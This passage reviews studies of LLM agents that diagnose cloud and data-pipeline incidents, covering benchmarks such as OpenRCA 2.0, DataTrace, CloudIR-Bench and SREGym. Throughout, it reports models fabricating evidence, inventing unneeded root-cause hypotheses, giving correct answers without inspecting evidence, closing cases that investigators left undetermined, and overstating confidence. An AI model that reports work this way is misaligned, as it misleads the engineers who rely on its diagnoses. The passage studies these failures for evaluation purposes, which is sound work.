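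Looking things up did help some models describe how a fault might have spread. Llama 3.3 gave at least one propagation path that existed on the GAIA map in 61% of one-pass runs, 73% of ReAct runs and 78% of Plan-and-Execute runs. Qwen 3 4B used the tools to explore the map in only 23% of its ReAct runs, and 2% of those on GAIA contained a path that existed. This measure checks only that a path's links are on the map, so a path can pass even if the fault never travelled along it.

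More evidence sometimes made the answers worse. When the researchers withheld the trace alerts, the share of runs with a correct hypothesis rose by up to 7 percentage points. They noticed that the models focused on the calls between services and overlooked other links, such as two services running on the same machine. Withholding metrics, however, typically cut the share of runs with the right component by 7–15 points.

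### Failures that predicted a wrong answer

To see which failures mattered, the team compared runs with a given failure to runs without it. Let *p*₁ be the share of correct answers among runs with the failure and *p*₀ the share among runs without it. The risk difference is *p*₁ − *p*₀, and the relative risk is *p*₁/*p*₀. "Risk" here means the chance of being right. For example, if 10% of runs with anchoring were correct and 30% of runs without it were correct, the risk difference would be −20 percentage points and the relative risk would be one third.

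Four failures stood out: anchoring, repetition without progress, arbitrary evidence selection and failure to update a belief. Each was associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in correct answers, and each made a correct answer at least 45% less likely. Fabricated evidence predicted wrong answers less strongly than any of these, so a correct diagnosis doesn't reliably show that the evidence cited for it is real.

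These are associations, and the failures may not have caused the wrong answers. A hard incident can make a model both repeat itself and reach the wrong conclusion. The researchers also report the figures by workflow, but not by model or dataset. Correct answers were much rarer on the market system, so any failure that was more common there would seem to predict errors even if it didn't cause them.

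Two failures, confused provenance and evidential insufficiency, were more common in runs with a correct answer than in runs without one, because of how the team counted. A run counts as correct if any of its three hypotheses is correct, and as containing a failure if any of the three contains it. Suppose a model's first hypothesis correctly identifies a memory fault and cites good evidence, but its second and third are weakly supported filler. The run then counts as both correct and insufficiently supported, although the weak evidence didn't contribute to the right answer. The same counting probably makes fabricated evidence look less harmful than it is, because a run with a fabrication in its third hypothesis still counts as correct if its first is right.

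Treating assumed tool output as fact was also associated with correct answers under ReAct, but with wrong ones under Plan-and-Execute. Riddell and colleagues point out that, of the runs with this failure, 69% under Plan-and-Execute also hit an execution error, compared with 7% under ReAct. The choice of model may matter too, since the Qwen models made some of the most procedural errors as agents but also had some of the highest scores.

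### Three causes for every fault

The prompt required "ALL THREE" likely root causes, each with a component, a fault type, a justification and a propagation path. Each case contained only one fault, so a model that followed the instructions and gave three distinct hypotheses had to explain at least two faults that had not occurred. The researchers noticed that when GPT-5 flagged confused provenance or weak evidence, the model being tested was often trying to produce a second or third hypothesis.

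They didn't test a version that allowed fewer hypotheses, so their data can't show how much of the invention the requirement caused. Experiments on other tasks suggest that the effect can be large. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked 13 models questions that the input could not answer, and changed only the format of the reply. One input was a viral post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies. When GPT-5.5 could answer in free text, it said 98% of the time that there was no reply data. When it had to fill in a required field for the mood of the replies, it invented one in all 40 trials. *Padding to k* (2026) finds that open-weight models pad a list when the output format sets a minimum number of entries.

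The models in the Waterloo experiment were under somewhat different pressure because they wrote their answers as ordinary text, which a separate model call later converted into fields. They could therefore say that a third hypothesis was weak, which a required field may not allow.

Models may still invent an answer when they have the option not to. Usman also gave five open models a reserved reply for declining to answer, but they never used it in 203 trials on the three fields where the inventions occurred. Tseng and colleagues' agents also reported faults in healthy networks, although their answer form let them report no fault.

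Dropping the extra hypotheses would also lose some correct diagnoses when the fault is real. On GAIA, Qwen 3 32B's first hypothesis was correct in 31% of one-pass runs, and one of its three was correct in 36%. Over 100 incidents, the 200 extra hypotheses therefore add about 5 correct diagnoses and 195 wrong ones. On the market system with ReAct, they raise the success rate from 3.5% to 8.8%, which is again about 5 more correct diagnoses per 100 incidents, but more than doubles the total. An engineer who can rule out a hypothesis in seconds may want all three. A better format would let the model give anywhere from none to three, since it would probably still give some of those 5 correct diagnoses.

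The experiment can't show whether the models would ever choose none. The prompt stated that a fault had occurred, and the experiment included no healthy cases where this was false.

### Newer models and automatic checks

All six models were small or old by late 2026. The team chose models that a company could run on its own machines, because telemetry may be too sensitive to send to an outside provider. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about the strongest current systems. However, *Beyond Fault Localization* found similar kinds of failure, misinterpreted evidence and unsupported reasoning, in failed diagnoses by the newer Qwen 3.5 Plus and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It classifies failures differently, so its rates aren't comparable with Waterloo's.

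A short program should be able to catch some of the inventions by looking up each cited alert in the list and each claimed link on the map. It could then reject any hypothesis that relies on one that is missing. Riddell and colleagues recommend running checks of this kind before an agent ranks its hypotheses, but did not test them.

*Beyond Fault Localization* did test a related remedy of its own, DiagGuard, which adds one component to ground a diagnosis in evidence and another to verify it. On two further benchmarks, DiagGuard made the targeted failures less common. It also increased the share of incidents in which the agent named the right service, with gains of 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points depending on the agent, model and benchmark.

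## The right service with an unsupported explanation: OpenRCA 2.0

An agent that names the faulty service may have traced the failure to it or may have guessed, and a benchmark that grades only the name gives full marks either way. A random guess would be right about 11% of the time in Hotel Reservation, an open-source test application that has nine services according to the documentation of *ops-lite*, a public set of test failures. Blaming the service with the most obvious symptoms works much better. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, found that in most existing datasets the faulty service also shows the most prominent symptom, and that simple rules matched the best published methods.

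An overlapping team later built *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that also grades the explanation, and tested 11 frontier models on 500 failures. On average, the models named at least one service where the fault had begun in 76.0% of cases, but linked that service to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. In the other 14.5% of cases, about one in five of the correct answers, the model named a right service but gave no valid account of how that service caused the failure. The 76.0% and 61.5% are shares of cases, although *Beyond Fault Localization* cites them as shares of agents.

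Under a stricter test, which requires naming exactly the right set of services, the models succeeded in only 20.7% of cases. Some failures start in two services at once. One case in *OpenRCA2 v1* (2026), a 500-case snapshot from May that could differ from the final set, has faults in the Hotel Reservation services Geo and Profile. An agent that names only Geo passes the lenient test but fails the strict one, as does an agent that names both and adds a third service that had no fault.

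### How PAVE reconstructs the path

It is hard to work out afterwards how a failure spread, so Fang and colleagues cause the failures themselves by injecting faults. Their labelling method, PAVE, traces each failure forward from the injected fault to the symptom. The *ops-lite* documentation describes a similar procedure, used on three test applications, in which software follows the fault outward one layer at a time.

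In a made-up case, researchers overload the processor of Geo, which finds hotels near a location. Search calls Geo, and also calls Rate, which looks up prices. Frontend calls Search and shows the customer the results. The labelling could go like this:

1. Geo's reply time rises from 5 to 900 milliseconds just after the injection, so the fault has taken effect.
2. Search normally replies in 20 milliseconds and now takes 915. Its traces show that it spends the extra time waiting for Geo, which confirms the link from Geo to Search.
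3. Rate replies as fast as before, so it isn't on the path.
4. Frontend is slow because it waits for Search. This confirms the last link, and the path has reached the symptom.

The verified path is Geo → Search → Frontend. An agent might notice Geo's busy processor and, without opening Search's traces, report that Geo slowed Frontend directly. That path is wrong because Frontend never calls Geo in this example.

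The injected fault is known, so the starting point of the causal chain is certain, but each later link is inferred from readings that changed at about the right time. *OpenRCA2 v1* also excludes cases whose causal graph contained a loop, so it leaves out failures in which services slow each other down. Like the original OpenRCA, the benchmark has no healthy cases, but each case includes a recording from before the injection, which could be used to measure specificity. A tester could give an agent only that recording, ask what went wrong, and count how often it answers that nothing did.

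### What agents get wrong about the path

*Beyond Fault Localization*, from August 2026, reaches a similar result in more detail. It shares several authors with *OpenRCA 2.0*, so the two are not fully independent. The researchers reconstructed the paths of 500 failures in Train Ticket, a ticket-booking test application, and ran nine agents on these failures using the model Qwen 3.5 Plus. Four were general-purpose agents, such as Claude Code, and five were built for root cause analysis, including RCA-agent from the original OpenRCA. The researchers also ran one of the general-purpose agents, ThinkDepth.ai, with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

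At the end of each run, the agent reported a root-cause service and a graph of how the fault had spread. The researchers scored the services in the graph (the nodes) separately from the links between them (the edges), using the same formula for each:

score = 2 × correct items ÷ (items reported + items in the true graph)

Suppose an agent lists Geo, Search and Frontend, and draws one link from Geo to Frontend and another from Search to Frontend. All three services are right, so the node score is 2 × 3 ÷ (3 + 3) = 1. Only one link is right, so the edge score is 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 2) = 0.5.

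| Agent | Model | Right service named | Node score when right | Edge score when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mABC | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| RCA-agent | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Claude Code | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Changing the model from Qwen to Sonnet gave ThinkDepth.ai 10.8 points more correct answers, but the explanations behind its correct answers were no better.

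An agent can get an edge score of 0.67 without reporting any false links, because the true graph can contain several routes from the fault to the symptom and the agent may report only one. If the graph has four links and the agent reports one correct route of two links, the score is 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 4) = 0.67. An engineer might need only that route. Omitted routes probably don't fully explain the score of 0.15 for mABC, a multi-agent system.

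Two of the researchers also coded the 154 runs in which ThinkDepth.ai named the wrong service, 104 with Qwen and 50 with Sonnet. They sorted the failures into evidence the agent never gathered, evidence it misread, and reasoning that didn't rest on evidence. These are some of the patterns, as shares of the failed runs:

| What the agent did | Qwen | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a link between services without testing it | 68% | 54% |
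| Never checked the resources of a specific component | 63% | 34% |
| Never compared the data with a healthy period | 52% | 26% |
| Took silent or missing data as a sign of health | 44% | 30% |
| Trusted the loudest anomaly too much | 33% | 42% |
| Confused the calling service's data with the called one's | 62% | 86% |
| Made up a fault state that was not on the allowed list | 20% | 82% |

Qwen mostly failed to examine the relevant evidence, while Sonnet examined it but misinterpreted it. The last row covers 41 of Sonnet's 500 runs and 21 of Qwen's, so Sonnet made up a fault state about twice as often despite being the more accurate model. Some of these cases may be breaches of the answer format more than mistakes about the system. The comparison with a healthy period is the closest thing here to an existence check, because without it an agent can mistake a long-standing oddity for part of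 the incident.

DiagGuard, the remedy built from this list, shows the agent a profile of the available data before the first query, gives it a checklist of commonly skipped evidence, and makes it reconcile its draft answer with what it has found. In one incident, researchers injected a disk fault into a storage node. The unaided agent blamed an advertising service that was always noisy, but with DiagGuard it went on to examine the storage layer and found the faulty node.

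DiagGuard improved accuracy in all 14 combinations of agent, model and benchmark. In the one comparison the researchers repeated five times, the accuracy of ThinkDepth.ai with ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, while the cost per incident rose from 9 to 16 cents. DiagGuard improved the explanations less. On a set of 57 incidents that six agents diagnosed with two models, the share of runs with an untested link fell from 57% to 45%, but confusion between the two sides of a call didn't fall (11.8% before, 13.6% after). The prompts that Kim and colleagues tried didn't reduce misreading either.

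### DataTrace: what did the agent open?

An agent can give the correct path in its final answer without having inspected it. If it knows that Frontend calls Search and Search calls Geo, it can write a plausible path without opening a trace. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) therefore record which pieces of evidence the agent inspected. Their agents diagnose data pipelines, which are chains of database tables that each draw on earlier ones.

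In Kwok and colleagues' main example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when the correct figure is $127 million. No test fails and no error appears. A date error has made the exchange-rate table supply the previous day's rates, and the mistake passes through the payments and revenue tables to the dashboard. One agent inspects the rates and payments and traces the dependencies, which covers all the evidence expected in the benchmark. Another reads little more than the dashboard figure and a build log, which covers a third of that evidence, but still names the exchange-rate table. The researchers call a correct answer a lucky guess if the agent inspected less than half of the expected evidence.

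OpenRCA 2.0 tested seven proprietary models on 64 tasks, twice each. The models found the root cause 48% of the time, and on average 18% of a model's correct answers were lucky guesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate, was right in 68.8% of runs, and 14.8% of those answers were lucky guesses. The figures for Grok 4.5 were 30.5% and 23.1%.

"Lucky guess" is a harsh name for many of these answers. All 75 came from tasks in which the pipeline raised an explicit error or a test failed, and the error text can name the broken column. All 105 correct diagnoses of silent faults, like the one in the exchange rates, had enough support. When Kwok and colleagues withheld the logs and made the symptom description vague, both accuracy and lucky guesses fell, which suggests that the agents had been taking the answer from the error text, as an engineer would. This is risky because an error appears where the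 pipeline breaks, which may be several tables away from the original mistake.

The benchmark also counts only one evidence path per task. In 7 of the 64 tasks, an agent that followed a single shortest route to the cause could fall below the halfway mark. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) labels alternative routes to the same diagnosis, but its case studies still include correct answers with an evidence score of zero. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) scores the key evidence an agent covers in each kind of telemetry.

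Rewarding agents for inspecting evidence can also improve their answers. When Kwok and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the unsupported share of its correct answers fell from 16.3% to 5.4%. Training the same model to imitate model investigations lowered its accuracy to 17.1% and raised the unsupported share to 52.1%.

### Does the responder need the explanation?

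During an outage, an engineer might reasonably want only the name of the service. If Geo is overloaded, sending requests to a healthy copy helps, whatever path the agent drew. Some evidence also suggests that agents can repair faults they can't explain. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) found that AI agents running scientific experiments could restore a system's behaviour without identifying the fault. In a small *DataTrace* test, SWE-agent, a coding agent running the old GPT-4o mini, repaired 12% of the faults that had put empty values into the source data, but didn't name the cause of any of them.

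The same test also shows that naming the right service is not always enough to repair it. When the fault was a badly joined pair of tables, SWE-agent located it 43% of the time but repaired it only 14% of the time. A service can fail for several reasons that need different repairs. Running more copies of Geo will help if customers have overloaded it, but may not if a new release contains a badly written query, since every copy will run the same query. The service's name is enough for an action that is safe whatever the reason, such as diverting traffic, but an engineer needs to know the reason before changing code or configuration.

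The engineer on duty also doesn't know the right answer in advance. In about one case in four on *OpenRCA 2.0*, the agent named no correct service, and an engineer would have to tell those diagnoses from the others. If the agent gives the path Geo → Search → Frontend, the engineer can check it by opening the trace of one slow request and seeing where the time went. If the agent is right about Geo but claims that Frontend calls it directly, the engineer will find no such call and may reject a correct diagnosis.

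Suppose a company accepts only diagnoses with a verified path, and its check is perfect. At the rates in *OpenRCA 2.0*, out of 1,000 failures it would keep 615 diagnoses that name a right service and reject the other 385, of which 145 also name a right service and 240 don't. The rule is worthwhile if losing a right diagnosis does the company less harm than chasing 1.7 wrong ones. A real check would do worse, because nobody in production knows where the fault started.

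A company could also keep the unsupported diagnoses and mark them as suspected. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) takes a similar approach to program bugs. Its tool gives a repair agent an ordered list of differences between passing and failing test runs. The differences are real, but the tool doesn't verify that one caused the next. The paper describes the list as evidence to act on rather than proof.

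Requiring a path would also catch some faults that don't exist, because the path has to end at the reported symptom. If Frontend is responding at its normal speed, there is no symptom for the path to end at, and a program can detect this by checking Frontend's response time. The requirement causes the most trouble where the telemetry has gaps. If Search records no traces, an agent may be unable to show that Geo slowed it down, even when Geo did.

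## Diagnosis from an incident report alone: CloudIR-Bench

Some incident-response tools have no telemetry, so they can't trace a propagation path. They predict an outage's cause from a written report. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models this way on public reports. The researchers checked the answers from three of the models by hand and found that only 26.4% of the causes were right.

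### What the models read

The 950 reports come from the status pages of Atlassian (429 reports), Google Cloud (176), GitHub (144), Microsoft Azure (120) and Google Workspace (81). Engineers at these companies wrote them after the outages, and 911 of the reports give a root cause. Every report describes a real failure, so CloudIR-Bench, like OpenRCA, can't measure specificity.

Reports written after an incident often reveal the cause, so two annotators went through each one and removed the sentences that did. GPT-4.1 then summarized what remained. The model under test received the title and this summary, and had to write the cause and the fix in its own words, without tools, telemetry or a list of possible answers. The models ranged from Ministral 8B to GPT-5.2, and by late 2026 all of them were well behind the best systems.

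The summaries don't quite match what an engineer has at the start of an outage. One gives the failure's length, five and a half hours, which nobody could have known when it began.

### What the wrong answers contained

For the hand check, Tran and colleagues drew 25 incidents from each of the five sources and read the answers of GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Of the 375 causes, 99 were right, but only 7 of those matched the recorded cause precisely. Nearly all the others lacked details. The 276 wrong answers break down as follows:

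| Wrong answer | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained made-up facts | 36 | 22 | 26 |
| Contained a reasoning error | 20 | 31 | 22 |
| Declined for lack of evidence | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Wrong for no identifiable reason | 28 | 37 | 38 |

Tran and colleagues attribute the errors to limited context and a lack of further evidence. The models named a generic cause, repeated the symptom, or made up a specific, plausible cause.

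The CloudIR-Bench paper also concludes that made-up facts and faulty reasoning are the main kinds of error, although the largest single group is the 103 answers that were wrong for no identifiable reason. The categories come from *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (Roy et al., 2024), an earlier study of Microsoft incidents. In that study, many answers with no identifiable reason for the error were too generic, such as an unspecified configuration problem, and others were plausible given past incidents but wrong. Such an answer contains no false statement that a reader could catch, so it is probably harder to spot than a fabricated fact.

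The models invented even more when they described the fix. Of the 375 fixes, 177 were wrong and contained made-up content.

### The file-upload outage

On 18 July 2022, Google Cloud and Google Workspace customers could create support cases but could not attach files to them. One model answered that the root cause was a failure of the file-upload function, likely due to "an issue with the backend service, API, or database". This answer restates the symptom, then lists three possible sources that cover a large share of the ways an upload can fail.

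The actual cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among servers. According to Google Cloud's incident record (2022), engineers were moving servers to new addresses to make the support service more reliable. The server that handled attachments wasn't ready for the move, so the change cut it off.

The model's summary doesn't mention a load balancer or a recent change, and neither did the public updates that day. The only information under their "Diagnosis" heading was that uploads were failing. Google Cloud first named the load balancer publicly on 3 August, 16 days later. Its engineers must have suspected the change much sooner, because they ended the outage by reversing it, but they had access to systems that the model did not.

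Two hours into the outage, before announcing any cause, the engineers switched off attachments so that customers could use the rest of the support system.

### Why word-overlap scores miss the error

Tran and colleagues note that the file-upload answer scored high despite being wrong. The benchmark's automatic scores compare the answer's wording with the recorded cause. BLEU-4 counts shared runs of up to four words, ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, and METEOR matches single words and their synonyms. BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by their meaning in context.

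Engineers often write root causes in the form "A due to B", where A is what customers noticed and B is the fault. A model can copy A from the report. Suppose the recorded cause is "Customers could not log in due to an expired certificate", and two models give these invented answers:

- "Customers could not log in due to a database outage."
- "An expired certificate blocked all logins."

In its common form, ROUGE-L is 2 × the length of the shared series ÷ the total number of words in both texts. The first answer, which is wrong, shares seven words in order with the recorded cause, so it scores 2 × 7 ÷ 20 = 0.70. The second, which is right, shares only "an expired certificate" and scores 2 × 3 ÷ 16 = 0.38. On BLEU-4, the wrong answer scores about 0.64 and the right one scores zero because it has no run of four words in common with the reference.

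Some of the benchmark's reference answers make this easy. The recorded cause of a 2022 Gmail outage, for example, is four sentences long. Two explain that a configuration change had affected how Gmail handles traffic. The other two describe delayed and rejected emails, in almost the same words as the part of the report on customer impact.

BERTScore is meant to compare meaning rather than wording, so two sentences about the same outage can score high even if they blame different causes. Each model's top answers averaged between 77 and 82 out of 100 on all five sources. GPT-4.1 scored 1.0 to 2.6 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 on every source, but in the hand check it got only one more cause right, 34 to 33.

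These scores are therefore not a reliable way to tell whether a change has helped. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 five similar past incidents, its BERTScore on Google Cloud rose by less than a tenth of a point, while its BLEU-4 fell from 1.93 to zero. Neither score measures whether the model named more correct causes.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge the weakness but kept the scores so that others could compare the results with earlier work. One earlier study, *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023), also had the engineers who had resolved each incident rate the suggestions from 1 to 5, which takes more effort but relies on people who know what B was.

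### Can a model signal that it is guessing?

A guess does less harm if the engineer knows it is a guess. In 2023, a team mostly from Microsoft tried to attach a reliable confidence figure to each predicted cause. In one case from their paper, machines became unreachable after an operating-system upgrade. GPT-4 attributed the failure to outdated firmware and called a firmware upgrade essential. The real fault was a bug in how the operating system grouped processors at start-up. An engineer reading the prediction would have had no quick way to tell it was wrong.

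The method in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *PACE-LM*, has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the new report and about 15 similar past incidents with their known causes. Before considering the proposed cause, it writes several analyses of whether this is enough evidence to reason about the incident, and answers yes or no after each. The share of yes answers is the first score.
2. GPT-4 then rates the proposed cause against the past incidents for truth, support and detail.
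3. A formula fitted to 2,000 incidents with known causes converts the two scores into a probability.

Confidence figures are well calibrated if 80% of the causes given 80% confidence are right. If only 70% are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. For causes written by GPT-4, 43.4% of which were correct, the average gap was 8 points with the question about evidence and 16 without it. Across the five set-ups the team tested, the gap was 5–8 points with that question and 16–22 without it. When the past incidents offered little evidence, the second step alone tended to overrate wrong causes and underrate right ones.

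Confidence figures can be well calibrated without being useful. A tool that attached 43% to every GPT-4 diagnosis would be almost perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help an engineer choose among them. GPT-4 also judged which causes counted as correct, using a threshold set with human labels. A separate human check is therefore more persuasive. People judged 86% of the causes given 80–100% confidence to be clearly or very similar to the real one.

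The method depends on the fault having occurred before. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can accurately evaluate a cause from the report without knowing about past incidents and the service. Their example of a correct high-confidence prediction is a recurring problem in which machines lose contact after a reboot.

Researchers have since had little success asking models how sure they are. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three prompting methods and found that stated confidence consistently exceeded the actual success rate, although it still helped to rank answers. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) tested a prototype assistant for Kubernetes, a system that manages software containers, and found that the model's reported confidence was poorly calibrated and varied between runs of the same incident.

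They replaced it with a label that ordinary code calculates from the share of data requests that succeeded and the number of other kinds of source consulted, such as troubleshooting guides. The label is consistent, but it measures access to evidence rather than whether the diagnosis is right. In one test, all 20 requests succeeded, which earns "Very High" under the published rules, yet reviewers found the diagnosis only partly correct. In another, 4 of 11 requests failed, which earns "High", and the diagnosis was fully correct. Of the six engineers interviewed, two found the label useful, and three ignored it under stress or thought it harmful.

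ARGUS's code also rejects a diagnosis until the agent has retrieved a minimum of evidence, such as the logs and current state of a container that keeps crashing. A model with only the incident report could not meet this requirement.

### When the report does not determine the cause

A report can establish which feature failed and who noticed. That is often enough to alert the right team, look up similar incidents and decide what to check first. But the report doesn't determine the cause if two faults that need different repairs would have produced the same report, and nothing else known about the service makes one more likely. For instance, a full disk on the upload server could have produced the same summary as Google's load-balancer change. A good answer there would be that the cause can't be determined from the report, with a suggestion to check recent changes to the upload service and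 the route to it.

Some incident reports don't contain enough information to tell whether there is a problem. Roy and colleagues describe an automatic alert that a setting on a group of servers no longer matches the central record. The alert is a false alarm if no customers are using those servers; otherwise, an engineer has to correct the setting. The alert contains no description, so the only way to tell the two cases apart is to query a database. A GPT-4 agent with access to the database and the team's instructions consistently recognised the false alarm. It was less reliable when the problem was real, because it often failed at an extra step of filtering the results.

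CloudIR-Bench counts an answer that declines to name a cause as wrong. The models declined just 16 times, so counting those answers as right would only raise the success rate from 26.4% to 30.7%. It is not known how often they should have declined, because Tran and colleagues did not ask engineers to diagnose the incidents from the same summaries. Roy and colleagues found it extremely difficult to write worked examples that reasoned from a report to its recorded cause, which hints that the models should have declined more often.

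The results also give an idea of how many correct diagnoses are lost when a model declines more often. On 97 hand-checked incidents, GPT-4, given ten similar past incidents, named 38 right causes and 48 wrong ones, and declined 11 times. An agent that could search past incidents and ask questions about the report named 34 right causes and 24 wrong ones, and declined 39 times. Engineers using the agent would have received 4 fewer correct diagnoses and 24 fewer wrong ones.

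A newer benchmark counts "cause undetermined" as a correct answer when the official investigation reached that conclusion. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested models on 64 transport, chemical-safety and vehicle-defect cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of them, but declared a cause in 17 of the 41 cases that investigators had left open. In one of those 17, a small aircraft lost engine power and hit trees, and Gemini closed the case even though it had written that the precise reason could not be determined.

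The researchers trained a small Qwen model on example investigations, some of which ended without a cause. The trained model left 94% of the undetermined cases open, but it reached a conclusion in only 45% of the cases that had one, down from 81% before training. Further training, which rewarded only the decision whether to close a case, brought that rate back to 81%, and the model still left 85% of the undetermined cases open.

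A rule based only on which agency investigated does about as well, so Bi, Wang and Ma also removed the evidence behind the conclusions in 23 cases. Gemini still closed 93% of them. The Qwen model closed 26% after the first round of training, but 61% after the second.

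## Healthy systems and harmless disturbances: tests on live cloud systems

Alerts often go off when nothing has broken. A sale brings in more customers than usual, or a server restarts and recovers within a minute. A test can measure an agent's specificity (how often it recognises that nothing is wrong) only if it includes such cases. Two demanding tests from 2026 don't measure it, and an older one that does has only six harmless cases. (The counterpart in code is a report of a bug that somebody has already fixed.)

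AIOpsLab, an early benchmark from 2025, let agents investigate a running cloud system instead of stored telemetry. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIOpsLab divides each failure into four separately scored tasks: detecting the failure, locating it, finding its root cause and repairing it. The detection task allows an agent to answer that nothing is wrong, so running it on healthy systems could measure specificity.

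AIOpsLab causes faults with programs that run as ordinary components, which an agent can find and switch off. In a test that included healthy systems, an agent could therefore identify the faulty ones by looking for those programs, without examining the application. Clark and colleagues hide the programs that cause their faults.

### A traffic surge that looks like a fault

For *AIOps for Reliability*, Szandała (2025) built a small online shop and staged eight kinds of event. Seven were faults, including a failed database, a slow network and a memory leak. The eighth was a surge of simulated customers, which slowed the shop but broke nothing. Whenever a metric crossed its threshold, an alert went out with the previous five minutes of metrics. Six of the 50 alerts came from surges.

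GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Small (all old models now) and a team of site reliability engineers had to name each root cause in one sentence. The prompt described the incidents as "synthetic infrastructure or application problems", which presupposed a fault. In a second round, the prompt added a list of the eight possible events and described the surge as "not an incident". Szandała calls this few-shot prompting, although the list contains no worked examples.

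| | All 50 alerts right, without → with list | Surges right (of 6) | Real faults called a surge (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% → 66% | 0 → 4 | 0 → 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58% → 74% | 0 → 4 | 2 → 2 |
| Mistral Small | 44% → 60% | 0 → 4 | 2 → 3 |
| Engineers | 62% → 82% | 2 → 4 | 3 → 2 |

Without the list, no model identified a surge. Of the three models' 18 answers about surges, 9 named the network as the cause, 3 a failed cache and 1 a memory leak, while 5 fitted none of the eight events. The study's abstract says the models often mistook harmless load for a security threat, but its detailed results don't support this. In those results, Szandała reports that Gemini and Mistral occasionally suggested an attack and GPT-4o never did. Only 3 of the 5 unclassified answers came from Gemini or Mistral, so the models probably rarely attributed surges to attacks.

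Szandała thinks the prompt caused the false alarms, because a model asked to explain an "incident" assumes that something is broken. This is plausible, but the list both showed the models that a harmless cause was possible and limited their choices to eight. The surges account for 12 of the 23 extra correct answers the models gave with the list.

With the list, GPT-4o also dismissed real faults, mistaking four of the eight network slowdowns for customer surges. It had never done this without the list. An engineer who trusted those answers would have waited for the surge to end while the network stayed slow.

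The engineers could tell extra customers from a slow network by checking how far the shop's second copy of its database lagged behind the original, a metric the models also had in their data. A slow network increases this lag much more than extra customers do. With the list, the engineers identified seven of the eight network slowdowns this way or by similar reasoning.

This study gives a rough measure of specificity, which was 0% for all three models without the list and 67% with it. There were only six surges, so one more correct answer would have raised a model's figure by 17 percentage points.

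### Harmless noise beside a real fault

Clark and colleagues test newer agents on 90 problems in running applications. The agent submits a diagnosis, then tries to repair the system. Another model grades the diagnosis against the known cause, and software checks whether the fault is gone and the application has recovered.

The researchers ran every problem with and without noise, which they define as a brief disturbance that clears up by itself and isn't the root cause. Every five minutes, the software starts two randomly chosen two-minute disturbances, such as restarting an unrelated component, delaying network traffic or using up a machine's processor time. The agent sees the symptoms of both the noise and the fault and has to work out which ones matter.

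Claude Code, Codex and Stratus, an agent built for incident response, each attempted every problem three times. The arrows show the change from runs without noise to runs with noise.

| Agent | Model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
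| Stratus | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Stratus | Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

Noise lowered the diagnosis scores of the three stronger combinations by about 10 percentage points. The run records show that the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure they were looking for, even when it was noise. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was already investigating.

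Except for Stratus with Sonnet, repair held up better than diagnosis because an agent can fix a system without knowing what was wrong. It may recognise a symptom and apply the usual remedy, or try something else when the failure persists. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one.

An agent can therefore repair a system but misdiagnose the fault. Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the share of runs in which this happened. For Claude Code, the share rose from 15% without noise to 23% with it. Customers could use the service again, but an engineer who later read the diagnosis might spend a day preventing the wrong fault.

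Agents can settle on the wrong anomaly for reasons other than noise. In one problem, a machine intermittently fails to read from its disk. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error-handling code in all three of their runs each, and neither ever proposed checking the disk.

SREGym doesn't measure specificity, because every problem contains a fault. But it adds noise separately from the fault, so a tester could run the noise alone and count how often the agent reports a failure.

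### Sixty faults in an hour

Engineers on call often face several problems at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a running application for a nominal 90 minutes. Software injects about 60 faults in the first hour, at an increasing rate, and removes each after 4 to 12 minutes, with about six active at once. The agent isn't told when a fault begins. It wakes every two minutes, reads all the alerts so far, and can investigate, file incident reports or change the system.

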